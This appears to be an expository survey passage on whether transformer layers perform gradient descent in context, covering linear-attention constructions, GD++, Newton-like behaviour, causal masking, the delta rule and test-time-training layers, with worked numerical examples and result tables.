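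The earlier example had keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, both with a value of 1, and an exact solution of $(1, 0.5)$. Suppose each pair is visible to the other and the step size is 0.5. The first layer subtracts $0.5 \times (1 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.6) = 0.8$ from the first key's slot, which falls from 1 to 0.2. By symmetry, the second slot also falls to 0.2.

| After layer | Label slots | Implied weights | Prediction for $q = (0, 1)$ | Squared-error loss on both pairs |
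|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2, 0.2 | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.04, 0.04 | (0.96, 0.48) | 0.48 | 0.0016 |
| 3 | 0.008, 0.008 | (0.992, 0.496) | 0.496 | 0.000064 |

The weights after layer 1 are half of $(1.6, 0.8)$, the state that linear attention reached in the per-token example, because both take one batch step from zero and this one is half as long. The delta rule got the loss down to 0.029 and then ran out of tokens. Two layers get it down to 0.0016, and reversing the order of the pairs changes nothing. (A causal mask would change this, because the first pair could no longer use the second.)

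These values are a favorable case for gradient descent. If the values are 1 and −1, the exact solution is $(1, -2)$, and each layer removes only a fifth of the error, so about half is left after three layers. The two keys point in similar directions, which makes it easy to return the same value for both and hard to return opposite ones. The matrix of overlaps $C = \sum_i k_i k_i^\top$ has eigenvalue 1.6 in the easy direction and 0.4 in the hard one, so its condition number, the ratio of the two, is 4. A larger step size would reduce the error in the hard direction faster, but any step size above 1.25 makes the error in the easy direction grow from layer to layer. Much of the research on trained networks concerns how they deal with this problem.

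### What one trained layer does

Von Oswald's group trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of new regression problems, each with 10 examples in 10 dimensions and labels from a random linear function. They compared it with the hand-built layer, set to the step size that worked best on average. The two layers had the same loss and gave nearly the same predictions. Both also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training.

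Two models can make the same predictions but compute them differently, so von Oswald and colleagues also compared the weights. After a correction for scale, the trained weights resembled the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets worked as well as using either. They then applied the trained layer 50 times in a row, though training had used it only once. When they reduced each update by a quarter, the layer's loss fell just as gradient descent's did, but without this reduction both diverged.

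Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that this outcome is the best available to a single linear attention layer. For inputs spread equally in all directions, the global minimum of the training loss is one gradient step on the average squared error, with a step size of

$$\frac{n}{n+d+1}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ the dimension of the inputs. With 10 examples in 10 dimensions the step size is about 0.48, and with 1,000 examples it is about 0.99. The optimal layer takes a shorter step when it has less data, much as a statistician would regularize.

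If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the optimal layer multiplies the gradient by a matrix $A$ before taking the step:

$$S^{(l)} = S^{(l-1)} - \nabla L\big(S^{(l-1)}\big)\,A$$

This is preconditioned gradient descent. With many examples, $A$ is close to the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix, which describes how much the inputs vary in each direction. The step is therefore longer in directions where the inputs vary less. But $A$ is part of the slow weights, so it suits the average training problem and does not adapt to the current text.

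The proof gives stronger support for the match at one layer. It also makes the match less surprising, because no solution within this architecture does better on this task.

### Deeper networks and GD++

Deeper networks did not match plain gradient descent. Two-layer and five-layer networks had lower loss than two or five gradient steps, and their predictions moved away from gradient descent's as training went on. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a variant they named GD++ described these networks much better. It takes the same step on the labels and also changes the inputs:

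$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - \gamma\sum_i k_i\,(k_i^\top k_j)$$

The same attention layer can do both, since both use the same scores and only the value matrix has to change so that it also returns the inputs. This update shrinks the inputs most in the directions they share. With $\gamma = 0.25$, the two example keys become $(0.66, -0.12)$ and $(0.3, 0.6)$, and the cosine of the angle between them falls from 0.6 to 0.28. With the best fixed step size, the next gradient step would then leave at most 28% of the error, compared with 60% for the original keys.

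GD++ appears only in networks with at least two layers because the new inputs affect the labels only from the next layer on. Changing the inputs in a one-layer network would therefore have no effect on the labels.

The fit between GD++ and the trained networks is weaker evidence than a fit with plain gradient descent would have been, because GD++ has more numbers to adjust. The researchers adopted GD++ after they tried plain gradient descent and it failed. For the two-layer network, which used the same weights twice, they tuned one extra number, $\gamma$. For five separate layers, they tuned a step size and a $\gamma$ for each, ten numbers in all, and averaging the trained and constructed weights no longer worked.

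Ahn and colleagues provide some independent support by deriving the same algorithm from the training objective. They looked for critical points, which are weight settings where the gradient of the training loss is zero. Training can stop at such a point even if a better one exists. When the layers cannot alter the inputs, they found settings with a gradient of zero, or arbitrarily close to zero, at which each layer takes a preconditioned step and all the preconditioners are multiples of the same inverse covariance. When the layers can alter the inputs, they found settings that alter them as GD++ does. If the inputs are spread equally in all directions, the algorithm is GD++ itself.

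In their experiments, three-layer networks with five-dimensional inputs reached these settings, with a loss close to zero, and remained as far from plain gradient descent as they were at the start of training. The step sizes also grew from the first layer to the third, which makes sense if each layer leaves the next an easier problem. For multilayer networks in general, the theory doesn't show that training reaches these settings, and Ahn and colleagues prove that the loss can have several critical points.

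### The comparison with Newton's method

These networks used linear attention, and most had no feed-forward layers. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used a network closer to a real language model, a 12-layer GPT-2 architecture with softmax attention and a causal mask. It was trained on problems with 20 dimensions and up to 40 examples. The paper concluded that the network behaves like a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient, and that it does not run gradient descent.

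Their main comparison is with iterative Newton. The exact least-squares solution multiplies $\sum_i v_i k_i^\top$ by the inverse of the overlap matrix $C$. Iterative Newton approaches that inverse by repeatedly improving a guess $M$:

$$M_{j+1} = 2M_j - M_j\,C\,M_j$$

Each Newton iteration squares the fraction of the error that remains, whereas each gradient step multiplies it by a constant. In the example with values of 1 and −1, the first gradient step leaves 80% of the error. Five more gradient steps reduce this to 26%, while five Newton iterations from the same point reduce it to less than 0.1%. Gradient descent would need 32 steps in total to get that far.

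Fu and colleagues froze the trained network and trained a new output map for each layer to track its progress. The predictions improved from layer to layer. For each layer, they then found the number of iterations of each algorithm that gave errors most similar to the layer's. From about layer 3 to layer 9, each layer was equivalent to roughly three more Newton iterations, and the last few layers computed essentially the exact solution. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially with depth, so some single layers were equivalent to hundreds of steps.

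A harder test used inputs with a condition number of 100. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, while the transformer did about as well as 21 Newton iterations, the same number as on easier data. The directions in which the inputs varied most and least changed randomly between problems, so no fixed preconditioner in the slow weights could have helped. The network must have computed the correction from the examples in its context.

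The evidence for Newton's method specifically is weaker. BFGS, a different second-order method, also matched the layers linearly, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method. They also prove that a transformer can run $k$ Newton iterations in $k + 8$ layers. But that construction needs a layer for each iteration, while the trained network seems to perform three iterations per layer, so it probably computes its answer differently.

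The disagreement with von Oswald and colleagues is also smaller than the two titles suggest. GD++ uses the curvature too. Each layer computes its correction from inputs that the layers below have already corrected, so the highest power of $C$ grows exponentially with depth, as it does in Newton's method. With plain gradient descent, it grows by only one per step. Fu and colleagues acknowledge later work which found that a variant of gradient descent can imitate iterative Newton and match its rate. Both groups reject plain gradient descent as a description of deep networks and find that successive layers refine an estimate, so they disagree mostly about what to call the refinement.

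*In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reports a similar surplus in a much smaller model, a transformer with masked linear attention trained to fit straight lines. Its average squared error, 0.000058, was comparable to that of four well-chosen gradient steps. The known construction needs a larger network to run two steps, so the trained network seems too small to be running four.

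### Recurrent networks on the same task

Fu and colleagues also trained a 10-layer LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, in the same way. It learned to do regression from examples, but with much higher error than the transformer. Its predictions did not improve with depth, and an output map trained on the first layer did as well as the full network.

They compared both networks with online gradient descent whose step size was set to fit the newest example exactly. For keys of length one, this is the delta rule with a write strength of 1. The table gives the cosine similarity between each network's errors and those of each algorithm.

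| Algorithm | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative Newton | 0.991 | 0.920 |
| Batch gradient descent | 0.957 | 0.916 |
| Online gradient descent | 0.806 | 0.954 |

The LSTM behaves most like online gradient descent, the algorithm that matches the transformer least well. Like online gradient descent, it predicts recent examples better than old ones. Five Newton iterations have about the same overall error as the LSTM but don't favor recent examples. Fu and colleagues suggest that an LSTM has to learn roughly online because its memory is limited, while attention can go back over all the examples.

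This is one of the few experiments that compare optimization across tokens and across layers on the same task, and the networks differ as the grid would predict. The LSTM improves with more examples but not with depth. The transformer also improves with more examples, but its layers further process the examples it already has. However, the LSTM's three similarity scores are close together, and a high score means only that the errors are similar. An LSTM also lacks the outer-product state and designed loss of a delta-rule layer, so its failure to improve with depth doesn't show that a stack of delta-rule layers would fail too.

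### Separate layers and looped layers

Gradient descent normally applies the same rule at every step. A standard transformer has separate weights in each layer, so each layer can apply a different rule. In the two-pair example, suppose the first layer uses a step size of 0.625 and the second uses 2.5. The first step removes all the error in the easy direction and the second removes all the error in the hard direction, so two layers solve the problem exactly for any values. If every layer used a step size of 2.5, the error in the easy direction would grow at each step. That step size is safe in the second layer because the first layer has already removed that error.

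If both layers must use the same step size, the best choice is 1, and 36% of the error can remain after two layers. Von Oswald and colleagues found a similar difference in trained networks, where ten passes through one shared layer did worse than five separate layers. But the advantage of separate layers depends on having learned what overlaps to expect. The step sizes 0.625 and 2.5 are right only for keys with these eigenvalues. The network also has no rule for a third layer, whereas the shared step can be repeated any number of times to keep reducing the error.

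*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) defines a looped transformer as a network that applies a block of one or more layers $L$ times with the same weights, so the number of parameters does not depend on $L$. Under the view that each layer is a training step, looped transformers are the closest to an ordinary optimizer, because their depth is the number of times they apply a single rule. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), an overview of the field, lists work in which looped transformers learned to fit data with far fewer parameters than standard transformers, or carried out multi-step gradient procedures.

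Looping during training can also change which rule the network learns. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) analyzes a single linear attention layer that iterates on its own output before answering. Training with more iterations brought the layer closer to a generic gradient descent solver and improved its performance on problems unlike those in training, even when its loss on familiar problems was already zero. A layer that has to work over many iterations is less able to rely on a shortcut that fits only the training data.

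Newer work has also extended the construction to softmax attention. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, consider examples that belong to one of two classes, labeled 1 and −1. Let $z_i$ be the input multiplied by its label, so that a weight vector $w$ classifies example $i$ correctly when $w^\top z_i$ is positive. Take the loss $\sum_i \exp(-w^\top z_i)$ and divide its gradient by the loss itself. A step of size $\eta$ is then

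$$w^{(l)} = w^{(l-1)} + \eta\sum_i z_i\,\frac{\exp(-w^{(l-1)\top}z_i)}{\sum_j\exp(-w^{(l-1)\top}z_j)}$$

The fraction is a softmax, so the whole step is an attention layer's weighted average of the examples, with most of the weight on those that $w$ currently gets wrong. The step needs the softmax for this loss, whereas the softmax is an obstacle for regression. The last token holds $w$ explicitly, so the fitted weights can be read at every layer, unlike in the regression construction.

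Zhang and Cao prove that training can find such a layer, and that looping it gives a classifier with guarantees on new data. But they train the single layer to imitate one step of gradient descent and loop it afterward. Their result shows that the algorithm can be learned when the step is given as a training target, but not whether a network trained only on final answers would divide the work into such steps. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) points out that earlier accounts of looped transformers had not measured when successive passes carry out successive steps of a computation. Supervision can force this correspondence, but shared weights alone do not guarantee it.

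### From regression to language models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small networks trained on regression, and there are good reasons to doubt that it carries over to language models. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, observe that the networks in these experiments are explicitly trained to learn from examples, whereas in language models this ability emerges from training on ordinary text. Shen et al. also argue that the hand-constructed weights have properties that the weights of real models lack.

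The tasks differ as well. In the regression problems, the examples contain everything needed for the answer, and the question is never ambiguous. Suppose instead that a prompt lists a few English words with their French translations and ends with a new English word. Fitting a curve to the listed pairs would not produce the French for the new word. The model must have learned it beforehand, and the examples mostly serve to identify the task as translation. In support of this, *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) cites evidence that replacing the labels in the examples with random ones barely affects performance, whereas a regression fitted to random labels would be worthless.

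*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes in-context learning in GPT models as implicit fine-tuning. Its argument starts from the fact that gradient descent on a linear layer and linear attention both add up outer products, a resemblance that *Nested Learning* also draws on. The paper then reports that in-context learning and explicit fine-tuning behave similarly in several respects on real tasks.

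The algebra doesn't establish that each layer is a training step. In a gradient step, one vector in each outer product is an error signal from some loss, whereas in attention it is whatever the value matrix produces, which need not be an error. Linear attention's linear loss likewise exists whether or not a layer is learning anything useful. The regression construction is more specific because its values must equal the remaining errors, which an experimenter can check. Fine-tuning and in-context learning both improve performance on the same examples, so one would expect them to behave somewhat similarly whatever the mechanism.

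Shen and colleagues looked for the correspondence in LLaMA-7B, a language model trained on natural text, and did not find it. In-context learning and gradient descent differed in their sensitivity to the order of the examples, and they changed the model's output distribution in different ways. These results count most directly against the claim that in-context learning resembles fine-tuning the model's own weights. They test the regression construction less directly, because in that construction the layers implicitly fit a much smaller model.

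Von Oswald and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning, and they tested some more realistic settings. When the input and the label arrived as separate tokens, as they would in text, a two-layer network learned to copy each label next to its input in the first layer and take one gradient step in the second. With a feed-forward layer below the attention layer, a network could fit sine waves by performing linear regression on nonlinear features of the input. But the match to gradient descent was looser in more standard architectures. A single softmax attention head could not reproduce one gradient step. Adding a second head removed much of the difference by canceling the first one's unwanted terms, but layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector and is standard in transformers, made the match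 worse.

*From Words to Numbers* (2024) gave large language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 numerical examples in the prompt, compared them with standard methods such as random forests, and concluded that the models are capable regressors. The ability is therefore not limited to networks trained specially for the task. But good predictions don't reveal the method behind them, and the paper describes the gradient descent account as still under debate.

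Extending the account to the translation prompt would require specifying what the label slot contains when the label is a French word, and what it would mean for a layer to subtract part of that content. An inner loss over words, or over the model's internal representation of the task, may exist. But until someone writes one down for a particular model, researchers can't check residuals layer by layer as they can in the regression experiments.

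## The view that causal models use both axes at once

The regression construction lets every example attend to every other. Language models have a causal mask, so an early example's label slot cannot hold the error of a model fitted to all the examples. *CausalLM Is Not Optimal for In-Context Learning* (Ding, Levinboim and colleagues, 2023) shows that each layer is still an iteration under the mask, but the iterations converge to the result of online gradient descent, which takes one step per token. A causal model can therefore iterate across layers and converge to the same result as an optimizer that runs across tokens.

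### Different weights at every position

Under the mask, the sum in each layer stops at the current token:

$$r_t^{(l)} = r_t^{(l-1)} - \beta\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i^{(l-1)}\,(k_i^\top k_t)$$

The second proposition in the paper states that the slot still contains an error, $v_t - S_t^{(l)}k_t$, but each position now has its own implied weights. They start at zero and follow

$$S_t^{(l)} = S_t^{(l-1)} + \beta\sum_{i=1}^{t}\big(v_i - S_i^{(l-1)}k_i\big)\,k_i^\top$$

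The subscript $i$ on the weights inside the brackets is important. Gradient descent for position $t$ would compute all $t$ errors with position $t$'s weights, but the layer takes each error from the token that stores it, which computed it with weights fitted to fewer examples.

This makes no difference in the first layer, where all the weights are zero, so every position takes a true gradient step. From the second layer on, the errors that position $t$ collects come from other positions' models, so the update is no longer gradient descent on position $t$'s loss. The query's prediction uses the weights at the last example, which has access to all the data but inherits the biases of the earlier positions.

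### Where the layers converge

The weights at each position are a sum of outer products, $S_t^{(l)} = \sum_{i\le t} a_i^{(l)} k_i^\top$. Proposition 4 shows that the coefficient $a_i^{(l)}$ is the same at every position from $i$ onward, so moving one position to the right only adds one term. Each layer adds $\beta$ times the error in slot $i$ to $a_i$. The coefficients therefore stop changing when every slot is zero, which means that for every $t$

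$$v_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} a_i\,(k_i^\top k_t)$$

Ding and colleagues write these equations as $y = aT$, where $y$ is the row of values, $a$ is the row of coefficients and $T$ is a triangular matrix of overlaps between keys. For three examples it is

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} k_1^\top k_1 & k_1^\top k_2 & k_1^\top k_3\\ 0 & k_2^\top k_2 & k_2^\top k_3\\ 0 & 0 & k_3^\top k_3\end{pmatrix}$$

The zeros come from the causal mask. They make the system easy to solve, since the first equation contains only $a_1$, the second only $a_1$ and $a_2$, and so on. Without the mask, every coefficient would depend on all the others and the layers would converge to least squares.

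Write $a^*$ for the solution. The distance to it changes at each layer by a fixed factor:

$$a^{(l)} - a^* = \big(a^{(l-1)} - a^*\big)(I - \beta T)$$

Proposition 5 identifies the solution. In the limit, the weights at position $t$ are those at position $t-1$ plus $a_t k_t^\top$, and the equation for $v_t$ gives $a_t = (v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)/\lVert k_t\rVert^2$. Putting these together,

$$S_t = S_{t-1} - \frac{1}{\lVert k_t\rVert^2}\,\big(S_{t-1}k_t - v_t\big)\,k_t^\top$$

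This is the delta rule with a write strength of one over the squared length of the key. The layers' own step size $\beta$ no longer appears. It affects whether and how fast the layers converge, but not what they converge to.

*Kaczmarz Linear Attention* (2026) proves that this write strength makes the smallest change to the state needed for the new key to retrieve the new value exactly. A trained delta-rule layer can use a weaker write for an unimportant token, but this limit doesn't allow that.

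The paper's title refers to the gap between this limit and least squares. Online gradient descent with a step size that does not shrink may never reach the least-squares solution, even with unlimited examples. The gap matters most when the labels are noisy, because each step fits the newest label exactly, including its noise. If some matrix fits all the examples perfectly, the updates can still approach it, but slowly.

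The paper's appendix also considers a variant that divides each position's sum by the number of examples it covers. In the limit, the old weights are then multiplied by $(t-1)/t$ before each step. This rescaling therefore adds forgetting to the implied recurrence, equivalent to a forget gate of $\alpha_t = (t-1)/t$ in the notation of Gated DeltaNet. This variant converged even more slowly.

### An exact match between depth and recurrence

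If every key has length one and $\beta = 1$, the layers reach the limit exactly after $n$ layers, where $n$ is the number of examples. Ding et al. do not state this, but it follows from their convergence formula. The diagonal of $T$ then contains only ones, so $I - T$ is zero on and below the diagonal. Each further multiplication by $I - T$ moves the nonzero entries up by at least one diagonal, so $(I - T)^n = 0$. Since each layer multiplies the error by $I - T$, the error is zero after $n$ layers.

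Therefore $n$ layers of causal linear attention, with the constructed weights, give exactly the same predictions from $n$ examples as one delta-rule layer with a write strength of 1. The reason is easier to see from the update for a single coefficient, which in this case becomes

$$a_t^{(l)} = v_t - \sum_{i<t} a_i^{(l-1)}\,(k_i^\top k_t)$$

Each coefficient depends only on earlier positions in the layer below. The first coefficient is correct after layer 1, so the second is correct after layer 2, and each later layer makes the next coefficient correct.

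The two pairs from before, with keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ and values of 1, show this directly. After layer 1 both coefficients are 1, and the weights at the second position are $(1.6, 0.8)$, the state of linear attention. Layer 2 lowers the second coefficient to $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$, and the weights become $(1.24, 0.32)$, the state of the delta rule. Adding a third pair, with key $(0, 1)$ and value 1, makes the pattern clearer:

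| After layer | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ | Weights at position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1.6, 1.8) |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | (1.24, 0.52) |
| 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.68 | (1.24, 1) |

In layer 2 the third coefficient falls too far, to 0.2, because its update is based on the second coefficient's old value of 1, which the same layer is reducing to 0.4. Layer 3 corrects this error.

With two pairs, both label slots are zero after layer 2, yet the weights at position 2 return 1.24 for the first key. The first slot is zero because it holds the error of position 1's weights, which do fit the first pair. Someone who checked only the slots would wrongly conclude that a single model in the network fits both pairs.

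The overshoot can be very large. Suppose 100 tokens all have the same key and a value of 1, so that the right prediction is 1. At position 100, the first layer predicts 100 and the second predicts −4,850. Halfway through the layers, the last coefficient exceeds $10^{28}$ in size, and it becomes correct only at layer 100. A smaller $\beta$ reduces the overshoot, but then the layers approach the limit gradually and never reach it. The match is therefore a mathematical identity between two algorithms, but it does not provide a practical way to run one of them.

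The identity also assumes that all layers use the same weights, that attention is linear, and that each example's label is in the same vector as its input. None of these holds in an ordinary language model. Even without a mask, training several layers did not produce plain gradient steps, so there is no reason to expect the identity to describe trained transformers closely.

### Two ways to solve the same equations

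The triangular system also appears in software for training delta-rule layers. The corrections that Yang and colleagues put in place of the values satisfy

$$u_t = \beta_t\Big(v_t - \sum_{i<t} u_i\,(k_i^\top k_t)\Big)$$

With keys of length one and $\beta_t = 1$, this is the system $y = aT$, and the corrections $u_t$ are the coefficients $a_t$. Other write strengths only change the diagonal of $T$, from 1 to $1/\beta_t$.

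The training algorithm splits a text into chunks, usually of 64 or 128 tokens, and collects the equations for each chunk in a matrix. Let $B$ have the entries $\beta_t k_t^\top k_i$ below the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the state entering the chunk is empty, the corrections are

$$U = (I + B)^{-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(\beta)\,V$$

where the rows of $U$ and $V$ are the corrections and the values. (Otherwise the algorithm also subtracts what the incoming state already returns.) Yang's group computes the inverse by forward substitution, which solves the first equation, inserts the answer into the second, and continues down the list. *Fast and Stable Triangular Inversion for Delta-Rule Linear Transformers* (2026) compares other ways of computing it, since every chunk needs one.

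Forward substitution solves for the coefficients one position at a time, in the same order as the recurrence. A stack of linear attention layers instead starts from a guess at all the coefficients and repeatedly corrects them all at once, a method called Jacobi iteration. The parallel passes in ParaTTT apply the same idea to a nonlinear state, which has no triangular system to invert.

For this construction, the per-token and per-layer readings describe two ways of solving the same set of equations. Both reach the same final values, but through different intermediate ones. In the three-pair example, at position 3, the stack of layers passes through the weights $(1.24, 0.52)$, which the recurrence never produces.

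Training can also lead a model to optimize across tokens through its recurrent state. *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression* (2025) analyzes how Mamba learns regression from examples and connects the result to online gradient descent, which makes an update as each sample arrives. It concludes that Mamba and the transformer learn from context by different mechanisms.

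### What the mask costs in experiments

Ding and colleagues compared causal models with prefix models, in which the examples in the prompt can attend to each other in both directions. In their first experiment, they ran the constructed layers on 40 examples in 16 dimensions, with labels from a random linear function and no noise. In both models, the error on the examples fell by a roughly constant factor per layer. The prefix model's error on new queries fell at the same rate, while the causal model's stayed above 0.1. This is the same problem as with the label slots, where every example looks fitted but the weights applied to the query do not fit them all.

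The limit's error fell with more examples, but it took over 100 of them to get below 0.01, which agrees with a rough calculation. Each online step corrects the weights along one key, which in 16 dimensions removes about a sixteenth of the squared error on average. The error starts at about 5.3, so it takes about 100 steps to reach 0.01, whereas least squares needs only 16 examples. Shifting the inputs away from zero, which makes the keys overlap more, slowed the causal model further.

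The second experiment trained 24-layer softmax transformers on 64,000 sequences of similar data. Some networks had separate weights in each layer, and others used the same weights in every layer. The table gives the errors on new queries.

| Task | Layers | Prefix | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Separate | 0.0025 | 0.016 |
| Linear regression | Shared | 0.0086 | 0.19 |
| Nonlinear regression | Separate | 0.00009 | 0.0029 |
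| Nonlinear regression | Shared | 0.00015 | 0.0027 |
| Three-way classification | Separate | 27.6% | 32.1% |
| Three-way classification | Shared | 24.1% | 27.0% |

The prefix networks did better throughout, as the theory predicts. But part of the largest gap, for shared layers on linear regression, comes from an extra penalty that pushed the outputs on the examples toward zero. Without the penalty, the error was 0.0067 for the prefix networks and 0.050 for the causal networks.

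The causal network with separate layers also did better than the theory predicts. Its error was 0.016, while the constructed causal layers could not get below 0.1 with the same number of examples, so the network learned something better than the online algorithm.

Some of the remaining gap may come from limited training data. The networks trained for 100 passes over the same 64,000 sequences, and the prefix networks began to generalize with less data than the causal ones. Shuffling the examples during training almost eliminated the gap in classification with separate layers (26.1% against 26.2%), but the gap remained in both kinds of regression.

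Other experiments found that causal masking reduced accuracy little or not at all on linear regression. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) compared a causal transformer with an encoder trained to predict masked labels on 20-dimensional problems. The two models had nearly the same error, and the encoder closely matched least squares once there were more examples than dimensions. The network that Fu and colleagues compared with Newton's method also came close to the exact solution despite its causal mask. The mask therefore limits the particular construction much more than transformers in general.

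Ding's group also tested larger models. They pretrained decoder-only versions of T5, a Google language model, from scratch with each mask, then fine-tuned them on instructions. They fine-tuned existing checkpoints of PaLM 2, a later Google model, with each mask. The tests were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and BBH, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. The prompts contained five worked examples for MMLU and three for BBH.

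| Model | Test | Prefix accuracy (%) | Causal accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 Base | MMLU | 28.8 | 28.0 |
| T5 Large | MMLU | 32.0 | 26.9 |
| T5 XL | MMLU | 39.5 | 30.5 |
| T5 Base | BBH | 27.4 | 24.8 |
| T5 Large | BBH | 32.2 | 29.8 |
| T5 XL | BBH | 35.8 | 32.0 |
| PaLM 2 Gecko | MMLU | 46.6 | 43.3 |
| PaLM 2 Otter | MMLU | 64.8 | 61.0 |
| PaLM 2 Unicorn | MMLU | 81.4 | 78.0 |

The T5 comparison is the cleaner of the two because each model kept the same mask throughout. However, its pretraining task, filling in missing spans of text, may suit a model that can use context on both sides. The PaLM 2 checkpoints had already trained on a mixture of objectives, and the researchers make no claim about models pretrained only with a causal mask, such as the GPT family.

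These results show that a prefix mask can help, but not that it helps by avoiding online gradient descent. The mask also lets the first words of a question attend to its last words, which could improve the model's reading of the question even if the model performs no regression. An experiment with PaLI-X, a 55-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, partly separates the two effects. The model was fine-tuned to write captions from four examples, and its captions were scored with CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions.

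With full visibility in the encoder, the score was 106.7. A mask that hid later examples but kept full visibility within each example lowered the score to 104.8. A strict causal mask lowered it to 102.3. The theory treats each example as a single token, so only the first drop, of 1.9 points, is relevant to it. The further drop of 2.5 points comes from masking within examples.

### Transformers trained to predict the next observation

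A transformer can avoid the bias by using its layers differently. In the study that introduced the Mesa layer, von Oswald and colleagues cite Ding's analysis and call stacked causal steps an "unconventional biased algorithm." They propose an alternative that changes the query without changing the errors at other positions.

In a simplified form, each position keeps a working vector $z_t$, which starts as its query, and each layer updates it:

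$$z_t \leftarrow z_t + \beta\,(q_t - C_t z_t), \qquad C_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} k_i k_i^\top$$

A linear attention layer can compute $C_t z_t$ by using the original keys as both keys and values. In the update, only $z_t$ has yet to converge, and it belongs to position $t$, so its error does not affect other positions. With enough layers and a suitable step size, $z_t$ approaches $C_t^{-1}q_t$. A final layer applies the linear attention state to $z_t$ to produce the least-squares prediction.

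For the two pairs and the query $(0, 1)$, the working vector approaches $(-0.75, 2.125)$. Applying the linear attention state $(1.6, 0.8)$ to this vector gives 0.5, the exact answer, whereas the delta rule gives 0.32. The full version adds regularization, and a momentum-like term can speed up convergence. The layers refine a separate regression at every position in parallel, and each position has one more example than the position to its left.

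To test whether training produces anything like this, the researchers generated sequences in which each observation was a fixed linear function of the previous one, plus noise. Each sequence had its own randomly drawn function, so a network had to infer it from the observations so far rather than memorize it. Each pair of neighboring observations serves as a training example, with the earlier as the key and the later as the value.

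The linear decoder, or probe, mentioned earlier suggested that the first attention layer brings the two members of each pair together. Attention scores from a seven-layer softmax transformer also support this, since its first layer attended to the current and previous tokens regardless of their content. When each observation revealed only part of the system's state, a regression needed several past observations, and the probes could recover about four previous tokens.

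The evidence about the later layers is strongest for the smallest network. A single linear attention layer, given tokens that already contained the pairs, learned to perform one gradient step almost exactly. A gradient step with a learned step size and learned starting weights reproduced the layer's outputs.

The error of six linear layers was close to that of six steps of the proposed algorithm. This agreement is more convincing because the researchers tuned the steps for the best performance, not to match the network. Probes for the next observation improved with depth and context length. Any network that predicts better at higher layers would show this, but probes for the preconditioned input $C_t^{-1}q_t$, which is more specific to the theory, also improved.

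The researchers could replace the 3,200 parameters in each attention head with 16 numbers and keep nearly the same performance, so the trained weights were highly structured. But they found the resulting formula hard to interpret as optimization and could not connect it exactly to their construction.

Full transformers with softmax, feed-forward layers and normalization gave similar results. Three-layer and seven-layer networks had almost the same errors as three and seven steps of the algorithm. When the observations had enough dimensions, replacing any single softmax attention layer after the first with a linear layer trained to imitate it made little difference, but the first layer, which copies the previous token, needed the softmax.

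This result counts against one rival explanation, in which the network finds the most similar past observation and predicts whatever followed it. Picking a single match requires the sharp weighting that a softmax provides, and predicting from that match becomes much less accurate as the number of dimensions grows.

A mistake made by the trained networks provides further evidence. The networks were tested on ordinary regression, a task they had never trained on, with examples in the order input, label, input, label. Their predictions improved with more examples but were worse than they should have been. The binding layer pairs every token with its neighbor, so it also treats each label as an input whose "label" is the next, unrelated input. With $n$ examples, this adds $n - 1$ false pairs.

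Least squares fitted to the same pairs, including the false ones, had a similar error curve and reproduced an early stretch in which more examples made the predictions worse. Many accounts of in-context learning predict that errors fall with more data, but few would predict this failure. Training a separator token to go between examples improved the network's predictions considerably.

The probes show that a linear map can extract a quantity from a layer, but not that the next layer uses it. These tasks also favor the hypothesis, because the best prediction comes from a regression on past observations or on features of them. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, proved that training leads to such an optimizer under certain conditions on the data, but that the optimizer recovers the true distribution of the data only under a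 stronger condition. A network can therefore learn to optimize in context and still make the wrong predictions.

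## The view that the inner loss does not explain the layer

A test-time-training layer takes gradient steps on its inner loss because its designers built it that way. Those steps may not be why the layer helps the network, since outer training adjusts the keys, values and queries only to improve the network's performance on its own task. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* that the steps are not the reason. In their experiments, a layer can fit its values worse while the network performs about as well. They conclude that such layers are a learned form of linear attention and do not work by memorizing keys and values. A lay summary on the paper's conference page makes the milder claim that memorization is an incomplete explanation.

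### The networks they tested

The main system is LaCT (large-chunk test-time training), from *Test-Time Training Done Right* (2025). Its state is a small gated network with three weight matrices:

$$f(x) = B\,\big[\sigma(Ax)\odot(Cx)\big]$$

LaCT sums the gradients over a chunk of tokens, often thousands, and updates the state once per chunk. According to *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026), the tokens in a chunk read from the state left by the previous chunk. In the language model, sliding-window attention covers the most recent tokens. The updates use momentum and Muon, an optimizer that orthogonalizes each update so that it is about equally strong in every direction it covers. After each update, LaCT rescales the weights to a fixed length.

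The second system, ViTTT, classifies images. Its state consists of a gated layer and a small convolution.

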